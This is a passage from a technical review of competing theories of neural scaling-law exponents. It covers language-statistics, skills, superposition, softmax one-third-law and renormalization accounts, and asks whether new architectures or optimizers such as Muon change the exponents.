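On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes 20 percent of the excess loss. When the fit includes four larger training sets, the measured exponent falls to between 0.149 and 0.175, which barely overlaps the calculated range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the usable context approaches the longest context the model can read, which would lower the measured exponent.

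Two slopes can agree by luck, so the researchers also tested the mechanism. For each n, they plotted the loss on predictions made from exactly n earlier tokens against the amount of training text, P. According to the theory, the nth token back should start to affect the loss only after P passes a threshold proportional to n^(2β), and the height of the curve should be proportional to n^(−γ). Dividing P by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should therefore make all the curves coincide. They did so on both collections, and values of γ or β well outside the measured ranges visibly worsened the match.

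LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories were a partial exception. Their loss fell at a rate compatible with an exponent of 0.185, but their curves lined up best with β at about 0.65, for which the formula gives an exponent of 0.25. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

The formula has no parameter fitted to the curve of loss against data. But measuring γ still requires trained networks, because there are too many possible contexts to count, so the researchers estimated H_n from the losses of their best-trained models. Several architectures gave the same curve, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, so γ seems to be a property of the text. The WikiText values rest on less evidence, with only three points for γ and six for β.

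Other measurements raise some doubt about the assumed form. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) compares a theory of random grammars with data on how prediction improves with context. Most fits are excellent, but for Qwen and Llama models the early improvement appears faster than a power law.

The derivation also assumes fast learning within the usable context. If errors within that context shrink only as P^(−δ), the exponent for the whole loss is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues estimated δ for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and it was always larger than γ/(2β). They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and n-gram models, which predict from counts of short token sequences. These methods do worse as the number of possible contexts grows. Deep networks that learn fast enough would form a universality class, meaning they would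 share the same exponent on a given text but have different coefficients.

These results all concern usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. In the WikiText measurements, correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the calculated exponent uses only the first. The theory therefore implies that the exponent should change once there is enough text to make longer contexts usable. Simon and colleagues cite the work as progress toward predicting exponents in advance.

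### What would change each exponent

| Theory | Exponent | What would change it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | About 4/d for size and data | Inputs that vary in more or fewer independent ways, as in another modality | More data of the same kind, or broader labels |
| Skills | α for size, α/(1+α) for data | A different spread of skill frequencies | Making every skill equally harder to learn |
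| Kernel | a for size and data | New inputs, or an architecture with different features | More data of the same kind |
| Language statistics | γ/(2β) for data | Text in which entropy or correlations fall at another rate | A new architecture that also learns fast within the usable context |

Synthetic data could change the exponent under any of these theories, but the skills theory gives the clearest calculation. With α = 0.4 again, the frequency of skills in natural text falls as k^(−1.4) and the data exponent is 0.29. If a developer generates extra examples of rare skills until frequencies in the training set fall only as k^(−1.1), the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/1.1), and the loss on natural text falls with an exponent of 0.4/1.1, or 0.36. The size exponent stays at 0.4 because the number of skills a model can hold hasn't changed. Generating twice as many examples of everything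 would lower the loss without changing the data exponent.

The same theory may extend to games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the frequencies of board positions in AlphaZero's games of Connect Four and Pentago follow a power law. AlphaZero learns from games against itself, so the distribution depends partly on how the system plays. An exponent that comes from the data may therefore still depend on the network.

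### Power laws without power-law data

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Maissam Barkeshli and two colleagues trained transformers on data without power laws. They drew a random graph of 8,192 points joined by 53,292 links, so each point had about 13 neighbours. A walker moved along a randomly chosen link at each step, and the transformer had to predict the next point. Nearly all the points had a similar number of links, and the correlation between the walker's positions decayed exponentially. The points are discrete, so the data also has no obvious smooth surface to divide up.

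Loss still fell as a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted the same losses worse, with mean squared errors about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data. Loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data contains no power laws.

But the exponents did depend on the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a series of datasets increasingly close to real language. The simplest was text generated from bigram frequencies, where each token depends only on the one before. The next step was text generated by transformers with one or two layers.

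| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from bigram frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The size exponent for real language is roughly half that for the bigram text, although the architecture is the same. So even if power-law data aren't necessary, the structure of the data could still help set the exponent, as the data-based theories claim.

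A power law in the amount of data, D, is not very surprising for the random walks, because one could learn the walk by counting how often each move occurs. The excess loss would then fall as 1/D, as in the regimes where Bahri and colleagues found an exponent of 1. The measured exponent of 0.75 is lower, so the transformers improved more slowly with added data than counting would.

The walks don't contradict Cagnetta and colleagues' formula either. The walker's next step depends only on its current position, so H_n reaches its floor at n = 1 and longer contexts don't improve the prediction. The remaining error is the error within the usable context, which shrinks as P^(−δ), and the theory doesn't determine δ. But the experiment does make a power law in the loss weaker evidence that usable context is what limits a model.

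In another reply, Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop in a network's internal activations even when the data have none. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in their models. They also report that the random-walk results depended on careful tuning, while those for language seemed more robust. They add that perfect tuning at every size might, in principle, remove the power law in model size, because a small network can often represent a better solution than its training finds. The size exponent would then partly measure how well the training method works.

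Liu and Gore go further and argue that general mechanisms in the network and its training determine the exponents, while the data affects only the coefficients. The different slopes on TinyStories and WikiText don't rule this out, because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted them to the total loss without subtracting a floor. Two datasets with the same exponent for the reducible loss could still show different slopes if their floors differed.

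## Or do they come from the network and its training?

Liu and Gore, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, build their argument on three papers they wrote with colleagues. Each paper derives one exponent from a feature that nearly all current language models share. Together the results give

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time, m is the network's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token), ℓ is its depth (how many layers it has) and L₀ is the irreducible loss. Their hypothesis is that current models form a universality class with these three exponents. Different text or a different layer design would change the coefficients c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ but not the powers.

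### Training time and the softmax

A language model first computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model has to make that token's logit much higher than the rest. With only two possible tokens, a logit that is higher by 2 gives a probability of 88 percent, and one that is higher by 7 gives 99.9 percent.

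In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly a one-layer network, the student, learns to match the output of a fixed network, the teacher. The student's loss fell fast, roughly exponentially, when the teacher spread its probability fairly evenly, but it fell as a power law when the teacher's distributions were peaked, with most of the probability on a few options.

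The student soon learns the right direction for its weights, and after that it mainly has to make them larger. Let s be the typical size of its logits. On most inputs one option is clearly ahead, and the student already gets it nearly right. The remaining loss comes from inputs where two options are almost tied, within a margin of about 1/s. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/s². This gives

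ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², so s³ ∝ τ and loss ∝ 1/s ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Halving the loss therefore takes eight times as much training, measured by the sum of the learning rates over all steps rather than the number of steps. The data determine how common near-ties are, which affects only the coefficient. The law holds while the student's logits are large but still much smaller than the teacher's. Once they get close, the theory predicts that the law will end and the loss will converge exponentially.

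*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) derives the same exponent for a slightly different problem. The researchers trained a one-layer student on labels that name a single right answer, and included the noise from small random batches. Both the loss and the share of wrong answers fell with exponent 1/3. If the learning rate falls during training as one over the square root of time, the exponent is 5/12 for the share of wrong answers and 1/6 for the loss. The exponent therefore depends on the measure and the schedule even when the mechanism is the same. Kühn and colleagues warn that uncertain labels can hide the effect, which matters for text because many next tokens are unpredictable. They see their mechanism as complementing the explanations based on data.

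For real models, Liu and colleagues used snapshots saved while the Pythia models were training. After subtracting a fitted constant for each model, they found that the loss curves for different sizes coincided and fell with exponents close to 1/3. The output layer's logits grew roughly as τ^(1/3) at first but then stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate, which did not fit the simple theory. They suggested that the weights were still rotating, which their solvable model does not cover.

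Seven months later, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) found a better candidate in the softmax that transformers also use inside their attention layers to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. In toy networks with one softmax in the middle and one at the end, the loss followed the one-third law whenever either softmax had to learn peaked distributions. In the Pythia models, some attention logits kept growing with an exponent near 1/3 late in training, after the output layer's logits had stopped growing.

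The exponent stayed the same, but the later paper attributes it to a different part of the network. The earlier paper had suggested avoiding the scaling law by designing models that don't output a distribution over the whole vocabulary at once. If attention is the bottleneck, that change would not be enough.

### Width and shared directions

A model of width m represents each token or concept as a direction in a space of m dimensions. Vocabularies exceed 50,000 tokens and widths are at most several thousand in most of the models studied, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Researchers call this overlap superposition. When one token or concept is active, it slightly activates every other one whose direction overlaps with its own. If the directions are well spread, the average squared overlap is about 1/m. At a width of 1,000, the typical overlap is 0.03 and its square is 0.001.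 If the loss is proportional to the squared overlap, it also falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this on a small network that compresses many features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them. They could control the amount of superposition, and they let the ith most common feature appear with a frequency proportional to i^(−α). Three regimes emerged:

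| Regime | Width exponent |
|---|---|
| Weak superposition: the network keeps only the commonest features | α − 1, if α is above 1 |
| Strong superposition, α below about 1.5 | 1 |
| Strong superposition, α above about 1.5 | 2(α − 1) |

The data determine the exponent in the first and last rows. The first row uses the same calculation as the skills theory, where the loss comes from everything the network has not yet learned. So the toy model contains both views, and which one applies depends on how the network stores its features. Liu and colleagues place language models in the middle row, because token frequencies have an α close to 1 and the output layers show strong superposition.

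Across four families of open models, they fitted a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They also found that overlaps in the output layers shrink roughly as 1/m, but this is weak evidence, since overlaps between randomly chosen directions would shrink the same way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these measurements do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. It proposes testing whether interference between features predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature frequencies change.

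### Depth and averaged errors

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the representation it receives. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) ask what extra layers contribute. These layers might build increasingly abstract concepts, divide a smooth change in the representation into finer steps, or make many rough attempts at the same job, with the errors of those attempts partly canceling.

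The first possibility fits the evidence poorly. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers updated 99.6 percent of tokens in small, even steps. The other tokens barely changed in those layers and were mostly the first tokens of documents. In deeper models the steps were smaller, in proportion to 1/ℓ.

The other two possibilities imply different exponents. If ℓ layers each contribute an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the errors add up to about 1/√ℓ, as the average of ℓ noisy measurements has an error proportional to 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. On a smooth path, each layer's error is about 1/ℓ², so the total is about 1/ℓ^(3/2) and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. Doubling the depth would halve this part of the loss in the first case and divide it by eight in the second.

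Neighbouring updates in the Pythia models were only weakly correlated, which suggests averaging rather than a smooth path. A fit to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs, with all exponents free, gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which is compatible with 1 and far from 3. However, toy networks that followed a smooth path also had an exponent near 1 early in training, and it stayed there longer when the targets were peaked. An exponent of 1 could therefore also result from incomplete training. Liu and colleagues concede that they have not derived the formula from first principles and cannot rule out other mechanisms.

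### From three exponents to laws for size and compute

A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. With that number fixed, making the network one percent wider means making it two percent shallower. The width penalty then falls by one percent of c_m/m, and the depth penalty rises by two percent of c_ℓ/ℓ. At the best shape these changes cancel, so

c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, or m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

The best ratio of width to depth is therefore constant. If m and ℓ grow in proportion, the number of parameters N grows as m³, and both penalties fall as N^(−1/3).

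For data, Liu and Gore note that large models see most of their text only once, so training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens D. The time penalty then becomes c_D/D^(1/3). Compute is C = 6ND, and with equal exponents the best split makes N and D both grow as C^(1/2). Each penalty falls as (C^(1/2))^(−1/3), which gives

reducible loss ∝ C^(−1/6)

The refitted Chinchilla formula gives an exponent of 0.178, close to 1/6. With an exponent of 1/6, ten times the compute removes 32 percent of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes 64 times the compute.

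With Liu and Gore's coefficients for the Chinchilla models, the best width is about 64 times the depth. A model with one billion parameters should have about 27 layers and a width of about 1,750. Its predicted loss after training on 20 billion tokens is 2.51, the sum of a width penalty of 0.22, a depth penalty of 0.11, a data penalty of 0.40 and a floor of 1.785. The formula by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 2.53. With ten times the parameters and data, the two formulas give 2.12 and 2.13. Fixing the exponents in advance therefore reduces accuracy very little here.

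### How strong the fits are

Liu and Gore fitted three families of models with the exponents fixed, then checked what happened when the exponents were free. *Skaling* also tested its formula on Farseer, an independent family of training runs.

| Models | Left out of the fit | Exponents when free |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 8 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters | The first one or two snapshots of each; the two smallest models for width and depth | Time 0.31 to 0.37 |
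| Chinchilla, 245 runs | The 10 runs with the least text | Width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20, data 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 404 runs | The 80 runs with the highest loss | Size 0.30 ± 0.01, data 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The time and data exponents are close to 1/3 in all three. The evidence on size is weaker. Liu and Gore themselves say that the Pythia models span too narrow a range of sizes to settle the width and depth laws, and that fit has only six losses from which to determine three numbers. In the Farseer models, width is always proportional to depth, so nobody can separate the two penalties. The Farseer size exponent is also three standard errors below 1/3. (Width and depth exponents of 0.87 and 0.97, as in the Chinchilla fit, would combine to give the same 0.30, though their uncertainty still allows 1/3.)

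Leaving out runs with little training is reasonable for a law that should hold only late in training. But for the Chinchilla and Farseer runs, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and then chose the cutoffs that made the coefficients most precise. This favors runs that agree with the theory, so fitting free exponents to the same runs is not an independent check. The choice of runs clearly affects the fitted exponents. The depth paper's fit to about 200 Chinchilla runs gave a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01, while the later fit to 235 gave 0.34 ± 0.01, a difference much larger than the stated errors.

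The agreement with Chinchilla is also weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because Chinchilla's exponents had been public for years when Liu and Gore proposed their hypothesis. But their hypothesis allows only an exponent of 1/3, which makes it easier to refute than the manifold and skills theories, which can match almost any exponent by assuming a suitable dimension or frequency distribution.

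### A different kind of universality

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) applies renormalization, the method that explained why fluids and magnets share exponents, to neural networks. Its conclusion is nearly the opposite of Liu and Gore's.

They started with an infinitely wide network in the lazy regime and added a weak nonlinearity. They worked with the patterns that the network can detect in its inputs, instead of blocks of molecules. They ranked these patterns, removed the weakest, which the network cannot learn from the available data, and rescaled the rest. The effect of the nonlinearity faded as the amount of data grew, so two networks that differ in this nonlinearity should behave more and more alike.

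The exponents that remain depend on the data and on the patterns the architecture can detect. Suppose the strength of the kth pattern falls as k^(−(1+a)) and its share of the target falls as k^(−(1+b)). Then one part of the loss falls with exponent b/(1+a) and another with exponent a/(1+a). For a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, these exponents are 0.25 and about 0.17, and the part that falls more slowly eventually makes up most of the loss. The details of the network drop out of this account, but the structure of the data still affects the exponents. In Liu and Gore's account, that structure affects only the coefficients.

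The two results can both be right because they assume different things. Peraza Coppola and colleagues assume weak nonlinearity, squared error and strong regularization, which limits how closely the network fits its data. They suggest that a change of loss function could enter as a small correction. In Liu and Gore's account, the softmax is strongly nonlinear once its outputs are peaked, so treating it as a small correction would miss the main effect. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add that even in their own model, the corrections fade slowly enough to matter at any realistic amount of data.

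### Where the two views disagree

Both families of theories fit measured curves, but they differ about what would happen if someone changed the conditions.

| Change | If the data set the exponent | If generic mechanisms set it |
|---|---|---|
| Text with different correlations | The data exponent changes | Only the coefficient changes, as long as the distributions stay peaked |
| Targets that are not peaked, or no softmax | The exponent can stay the same if the statistics of the text do | The one-third law disappears |
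| Layers that build on one another instead of averaging | The data exponent stays if the network still learns fast enough | The depth exponent changes, and with it the size exponent |

The difference greatly affects forecasts. The language-statistics theory of Cagnetta and colleagues gives data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19. With an exponent of 0.17, training on a thousand times as much data cuts the loss due to limited data to 31 percent of its original value. With an exponent of 1/3, it cuts that loss to 10 percent. Halving the loss takes 59 times as much data with an exponent of 0.17 and 8 times as much with 1/3.

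Part of the gap may come from the floor, which Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract. Where the floor makes up half the total loss, a reducible exponent of 1/3 looks like 1/6, or 0.17. The floor could also explain why the TinyStories exponent was lower with larger training sets, but it doesn't so easily explain why the curves for different context lengths coincided after rescaling.

Liu and Gore propose that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's output distributions are fairly flat, the softmax is nearly linear, and the data determine the exponent. Later, the distributions become peaked and the one-third law applies. They point out that early language-model training agrees with exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, and that the loss falls more steeply afterwards. If they are right, extrapolating from early training would underestimate later improvement. For example,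 if the exponent changes from 0.17 to 1/3 after the first 32-fold increase in data, a total increase of a thousandfold leaves about 18 percent of the loss instead of 31 percent.

### Experiments that would decide

The proposed reconciliation is fairly easy to test. Researchers could repeat the TinyStories and WikiText runs, record the size of the logits in the attention and output layers, and see whether the slope changes when the logits enter the peaked regime. If the logits were already well inside that regime and the reducible loss still fell with an exponent near 0.17, the reconciliation would fail.

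A second experiment would train one architecture on artificial languages with different correlations but equally peaked next-token distributions. Researchers could calculate each language's loss floor exactly instead of fitting it. The nearest existing evidence is the series by Barkeshli and colleagues, in which the data exponent changed with the dataset although the architecture stayed the same. That counts against the view that data change only the coefficients. But the random walks in that series may fall outside the one-third theory, because every possible next point is exactly as likely as the others, so there are none of the near-ties the derivation needs. The gap between bigram text (0.55) and real web text (0.41) is harder to dismiss.

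One could also separate training time from data, which nearly always grow together. Suppose two runs read the same text with the same learning rate, but one uses batches twice as large and so takes half as many steps. If the loss depends on training time, the run with fewer steps should have a 26 percent higher time penalty, provided both batches are large enough to average out most of the noise. The two losses should be about the same if the amount of text matters instead. Repeating text would also separate the two, because it adds steps without adding new text. Liu and Gore think that extra passes over good, varied text could keep lowering the loss, whereas in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory the number of distinct tokens limits how much context a model can learn to use.

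The most useful experiment on the size exponent would vary width and depth independently over a much wider range than the Pythia models cover, and train every model until its loss stops falling. That would show whether the depth exponent stays at 1 or rises toward 3 once training is complete.

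## Can a new architecture or optimizer change the exponent?

Most researchers expect a better architecture or optimizer to lower the loss curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues saw this in 2017 when they changed the network design and when they switched to Adam. Both families of theories suggest the same result, as long as the new method learns the same structure in the data or keeps the same mechanisms. But there are exceptions, including one in language models with billions of parameters.

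### What a steeper curve is worth

Suppose the reducible loss is A_old/C^γ_old under an old method and A_new/C^γ_new under a new one, and both have the same floor. The compute multiplier is the compute the old method needs to reach some loss, divided by the compute the new method needs. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the new method's compute gives

multiplier = (A_old/A_new)^(1/γ_new) × C^(1 − γ_old/γ_new)

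where C is the old method's compute. If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. With both exponents at 0.11, for example, a coefficient 5 percent lower gives a multiplier of 1.6 whether the budget is 10^20 or 10^25 operations. If the new exponent is 0.12 instead, the multiplier grows by 21 percent with each tenfold increase in compute and more than triples over a millionfold increase.

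The formula holds only if both methods have the same floor. If the new method also had a lower floor, it could reach losses that the old method could not with any amount of compute, and the multiplier would have no upper limit.

### Growing a model during training

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that two changes to the transformer steepen its scaling curve. The researchers divided the transformer's stack of blocks into an opening, a middle and a closing group. In the design that gained most, the model starts with two middle groups in a row. Somewhere between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training, the researchers copy both, and the four groups then train separately. This grew their largest model from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters and from 35 blocks to 53.

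The second change is a boundary operator between groups. In an ordinary transformer, the running representation of the text grows from block to block, so later blocks change it proportionally less. The operator rescales the representation to a standard size and adds back the output of the opening group.

For each design, Chen and colleagues trained a series of models on web text, with compute ranging from about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The table gives compute multipliers relative to an ordinary transformer. The first figure in the last row follows from the ratio they report between the two growing designs.

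| Design | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOP | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More blocks, no operator | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| More blocks and operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| More blocks, operator and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| The same, with all middle groups sharing one set of weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |

Extra blocks alone give a constant gain, but the operator and growth each give a gain that rises with compute. The fitted exponent is 0.1113 for the ordinary transformer and 0.1168 for the growing design with separate weights. By the formula above, that difference should raise the multiplier by 24 percent over a hundredfold increase in compute. The measured multiplier rose 19 percent, from 1.30 to 1.55.

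A difference of 0.005 in an exponent could easily come from tuning, so Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately, including its learning rate at different sizes and its ratio of tokens to parameters. When they gave the operator-only design the ordinary transformer's settings, its loss at one size rose by only 0.008, but its advantage over the transformer no longer grew with compute. Earlier studies that reused a baseline's settings could have missed such effects. Poor tuning can also exaggerate them, because the ordinary transformer's performance fell most when settings were held constant across sizes, which made the new designs look better than they were.

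Chen and colleagues think that ordinary transformers waste a growing share of their blocks as they get deeper. The operator's gain became constant when they scaled width but kept depth fixed, which supports this fairly directly. They also decoded a prediction after each block to see how far into the network it kept changing substantially. At 10^20 FLOP, this depth was 20 blocks in the deeper design without the operator and 24 with it. The growing design reached 36, but this is less informative because that design ends up with about 50% more blocks.

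To test the law beyond the fitted range, they repeated the comparison on a second collection of web text and then trained the 7.4-billion-parameter model with 1.23 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the largest compute used in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. Its score on 22 language tasks was 0.387, compared with a forecast of 0.384.

This is good evidence that the growing design keeps improving about as fast as its curve predicts, but weaker evidence about the gap between the designs. Chen and colleagues did not train an ordinary transformer at that scale, so their multiplier of 1.8 there comes from comparing two fitted curves. The curve missed by 0.03 in the favorable direction, but that is about four times the tuning error that hid the operator's growing gain.

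Chen and colleagues' projected multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP is a much longer extrapolation, to about 8,000 times the compute of the held-out run. On the second text collection, the exponents are 0.1095 and 0.1146, so the multiplier grows as C^0.0445 and takes nearly six million times the compute to double. Small errors in the exponents can therefore change the projection a lot. Chen and colleagues report a standard error below 0.001 for each exponent in their main experiments. If both errors were that large and independent, the projected multiplier would range from about 2.0 to 3.5 within two standard errors.

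The 7.4-billion-parameter model also matched an estimated score for the 13-billion-parameter version of 2020's GPT-3 with roughly a twentieth of the compute. By the fitted curves, the new architecture accounts for a factor of only 1.8 of this saving. Most of the rest presumably comes from better data and other training advances since 2020.

### Muon and AdamW in language models

Most language models are trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The main alternative is now Muon, which adjusts each update to a weight matrix to be about equally strong in all the directions it affects. Muon clearly helps, but researchers have disagreed about whether its advantage lasts as models grow.

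Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found a multiplier close to 1.4 for Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, in models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They set the learning rate by μP, a recipe for transferring settings from narrow networks to wide ones, and made weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, proportional to 1/width. Under the standard scaling of these settings, the gain quickly vanished. They suspect that incorrect scaling explains why other studies saw Muon's advantage fade. Compute comparisons based on loss are also sensitive to small differences in loss. If the total loss falls with an exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to a 40 percent difference in compute.

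*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives the most pessimistic forecast for Muon. It fits the standard loss formula separately to each optimizer. The size exponent is 0.156 for AdamW and 0.186 for Muon, and the data exponent is 0.280 for AdamW and 0.207 for Muon. At 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the fits predict a higher loss for Muon (2.573) than for AdamW (2.571), but the difference is smaller than the errors of the two fits, 0.003 and 0.005. The fits also give an irreducible loss of 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon, although it should depend on the text and not on the optimizer.

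Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, explain why fitting a separate scaling law for each optimizer is unreliable. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimizers, in more than 250 runs. Separate fits gave size exponents of 0.49 for AdamW and 0.40 for Muon. But AdamW's size coefficient was 4,966, with a standard deviation of 4,612 across fits that each left out one run. The fits are unstable because a change in the exponent can be nearly offset by a change in the coefficient, as in the two fits of the Chinchilla data.

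They therefore kept AdamW's five fitted values for all the optimizers and gave each of the others just two numbers of its own:

L = E + A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β

Here ρ_N and ρ_D are how many times larger the model and the dataset effectively become. This formula matches the fitted runs less closely than separate fits do. But its error was less than half that of the separate fits when both were fitted to models below one billion parameters and used to predict the losses at 1.5 billion.

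Compute is 6ND, so an optimizer with these factors performs like AdamW with ρ_N × ρ_D times the compute at every scale. For Muon, the product is 2.0 in one family of models and 1.4 in another, which has a different architecture and was trained on different text. The second family resembles Meta's Llama models, as do the models in which Qiu and colleagues found a gain of 1.4. They cite an earlier report of a gain of 2 as conflicting with other results. The studies may disagree partly because the coefficient itself varies with the architecture and data.

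The better forecasts do not prove that the exponents are equal, because the separate fits had standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.08 on their exponents, too large to detect a difference as small as the one Chen and colleagues found between architectures. Chen and colleagues also found that Muon's gain over Adam was constant when only width grew but shrank when depth grew too. A roughly constant gain is the best summary of the evidence up to about 1.5 billion parameters, but the gain may not stay constant in much deeper networks.

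### Optimizers in toy models

The largest effect of an optimizer on an exponent comes from a much simpler setting, random-feature regression, in which training adjusts only how to combine fixed random features. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) used inputs whose statistics roughly resemble those of language. It found a size exponent of 0.12 for plain gradient descent and 0.31 for the natural gradient, which corrects for the unequal strength of different patterns in the features. At these exponents, halving the loss takes more than 300 times as many features with gradient descent, but only about nine times as many with the natural gradient.

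Plain gradient descent learns strong patterns first and weak ones very slowly. When patterns differed less in strength, the gap between the exponents shrank to 0.055. Ramani and Jain argue that the optimizer changes the relation between size and loss, not only the speed of training. But they gave gradient descent 2,000 steps at every size, while they computed the natural-gradient solution directly. The problem is ordinary linear regression, so with enough steps gradient descent would approach the same solution. Gradient descent's low exponent is therefore at least partly a result of stopping early.

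Ramani and Jain's stand-ins for AdamW and Muon had exponents of 0.16 and 0.31. If that difference carried over to language models, Muon's advantage, measured in parameters, would grow about 2.6-fold as models grew from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. No language-model study covered here found growth like that. Ramani and Jain say it is an open question whether their results transfer to large models, since their networks cannot learn new features.

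Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in another toy model. They used seven optimizers to train a single softmax layer to imitate a fixed one, the problem from which theorists had derived the one-third law. They split the loss into a part due to the weights still being too small and a part due to the weights pointing in slightly the wrong direction. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches, the two parts fell over training steps with exponents of 0.35 and 0.33. Under Adam the exponents were 0.48 and 0.08, so the total loss in a single run did not follow a single power law.

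But the best learning rate for Adam depends on the amount of data. A higher rate makes the weights grow faster but disturbs their direction more. Call the two exponents a and b. In an approximate version of the theory, raising the learning rate by a factor z divides the first part of the loss by z^a and multiplies the second by z^(2a). The best z keeps the two parts in a fixed proportion as the data D grow, which requires

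z^(3a) ∝ D^(b − a), so loss ∝ D^(−(2a + b)/3)

The theory also implies that 2a + b = 1 for each optimizer, which makes the data exponent 1/3. For Adam, the measured value of 2a + b is 1.04. When the researchers tuned the learning rate for each amount of data, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 under both SGD and Adam. Six of the seven optimizers, including Muon, had exponents within 2.5 percent of 1/3, and the seventh came close only when the researchers also tuned the batch size.

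The two toy results are compatible because Ramani and Jain varied model size with a fixed number of steps, whereas Lee and colleagues varied the amount of data and retuned for each amount. An optimizer can change the exponent measured along one training run, or at one fixed setting, without changing how the best achievable loss scales. Lee and colleagues' result supports the universality hypothesis of two co-authors, Liu and Gore, but it comes from a single layer without weight decay. No one has tested the relation between a and b in a transformer.

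### Equal loss with different representations

Even if two optimizers share a loss exponent, other quantities inside the network may scale differently. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, trained GPT-style models based on a 160-million-parameter design and widened their feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, up to eightfold. They then measured how many independent directions the activations in those layers used. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activations in different directions, their stricter measure is

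(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four directions with equal variances count as 4 effective directions, while four with variances of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as only 1.6. For rare tokens, the number of effective directions grew as width to the power 0.44 under AdamW and 1.02 under Muon. Doubling the width therefore increased the number by about 36 percent under AdamW and slightly more than doubled it under Muon. The AdamW fit explains only 66 percent of the variation in its data points.

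With longer training, some AdamW models matched the loss of models trained with Dion, an optimizer related to Muon, but their activations still had a different structure. The difference is therefore not only due to AdamW having trained less well. A scaling law for loss can carry over to a new optimizer even if a law for the network's internal representations does not. Predicting what monitoring tools will find inside a larger model requires a law for representations.

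### From LSTMs to transformers

The clearest historical change of exponent came when transformers replaced LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress in the field. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of network for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the reduction was larger at lower loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

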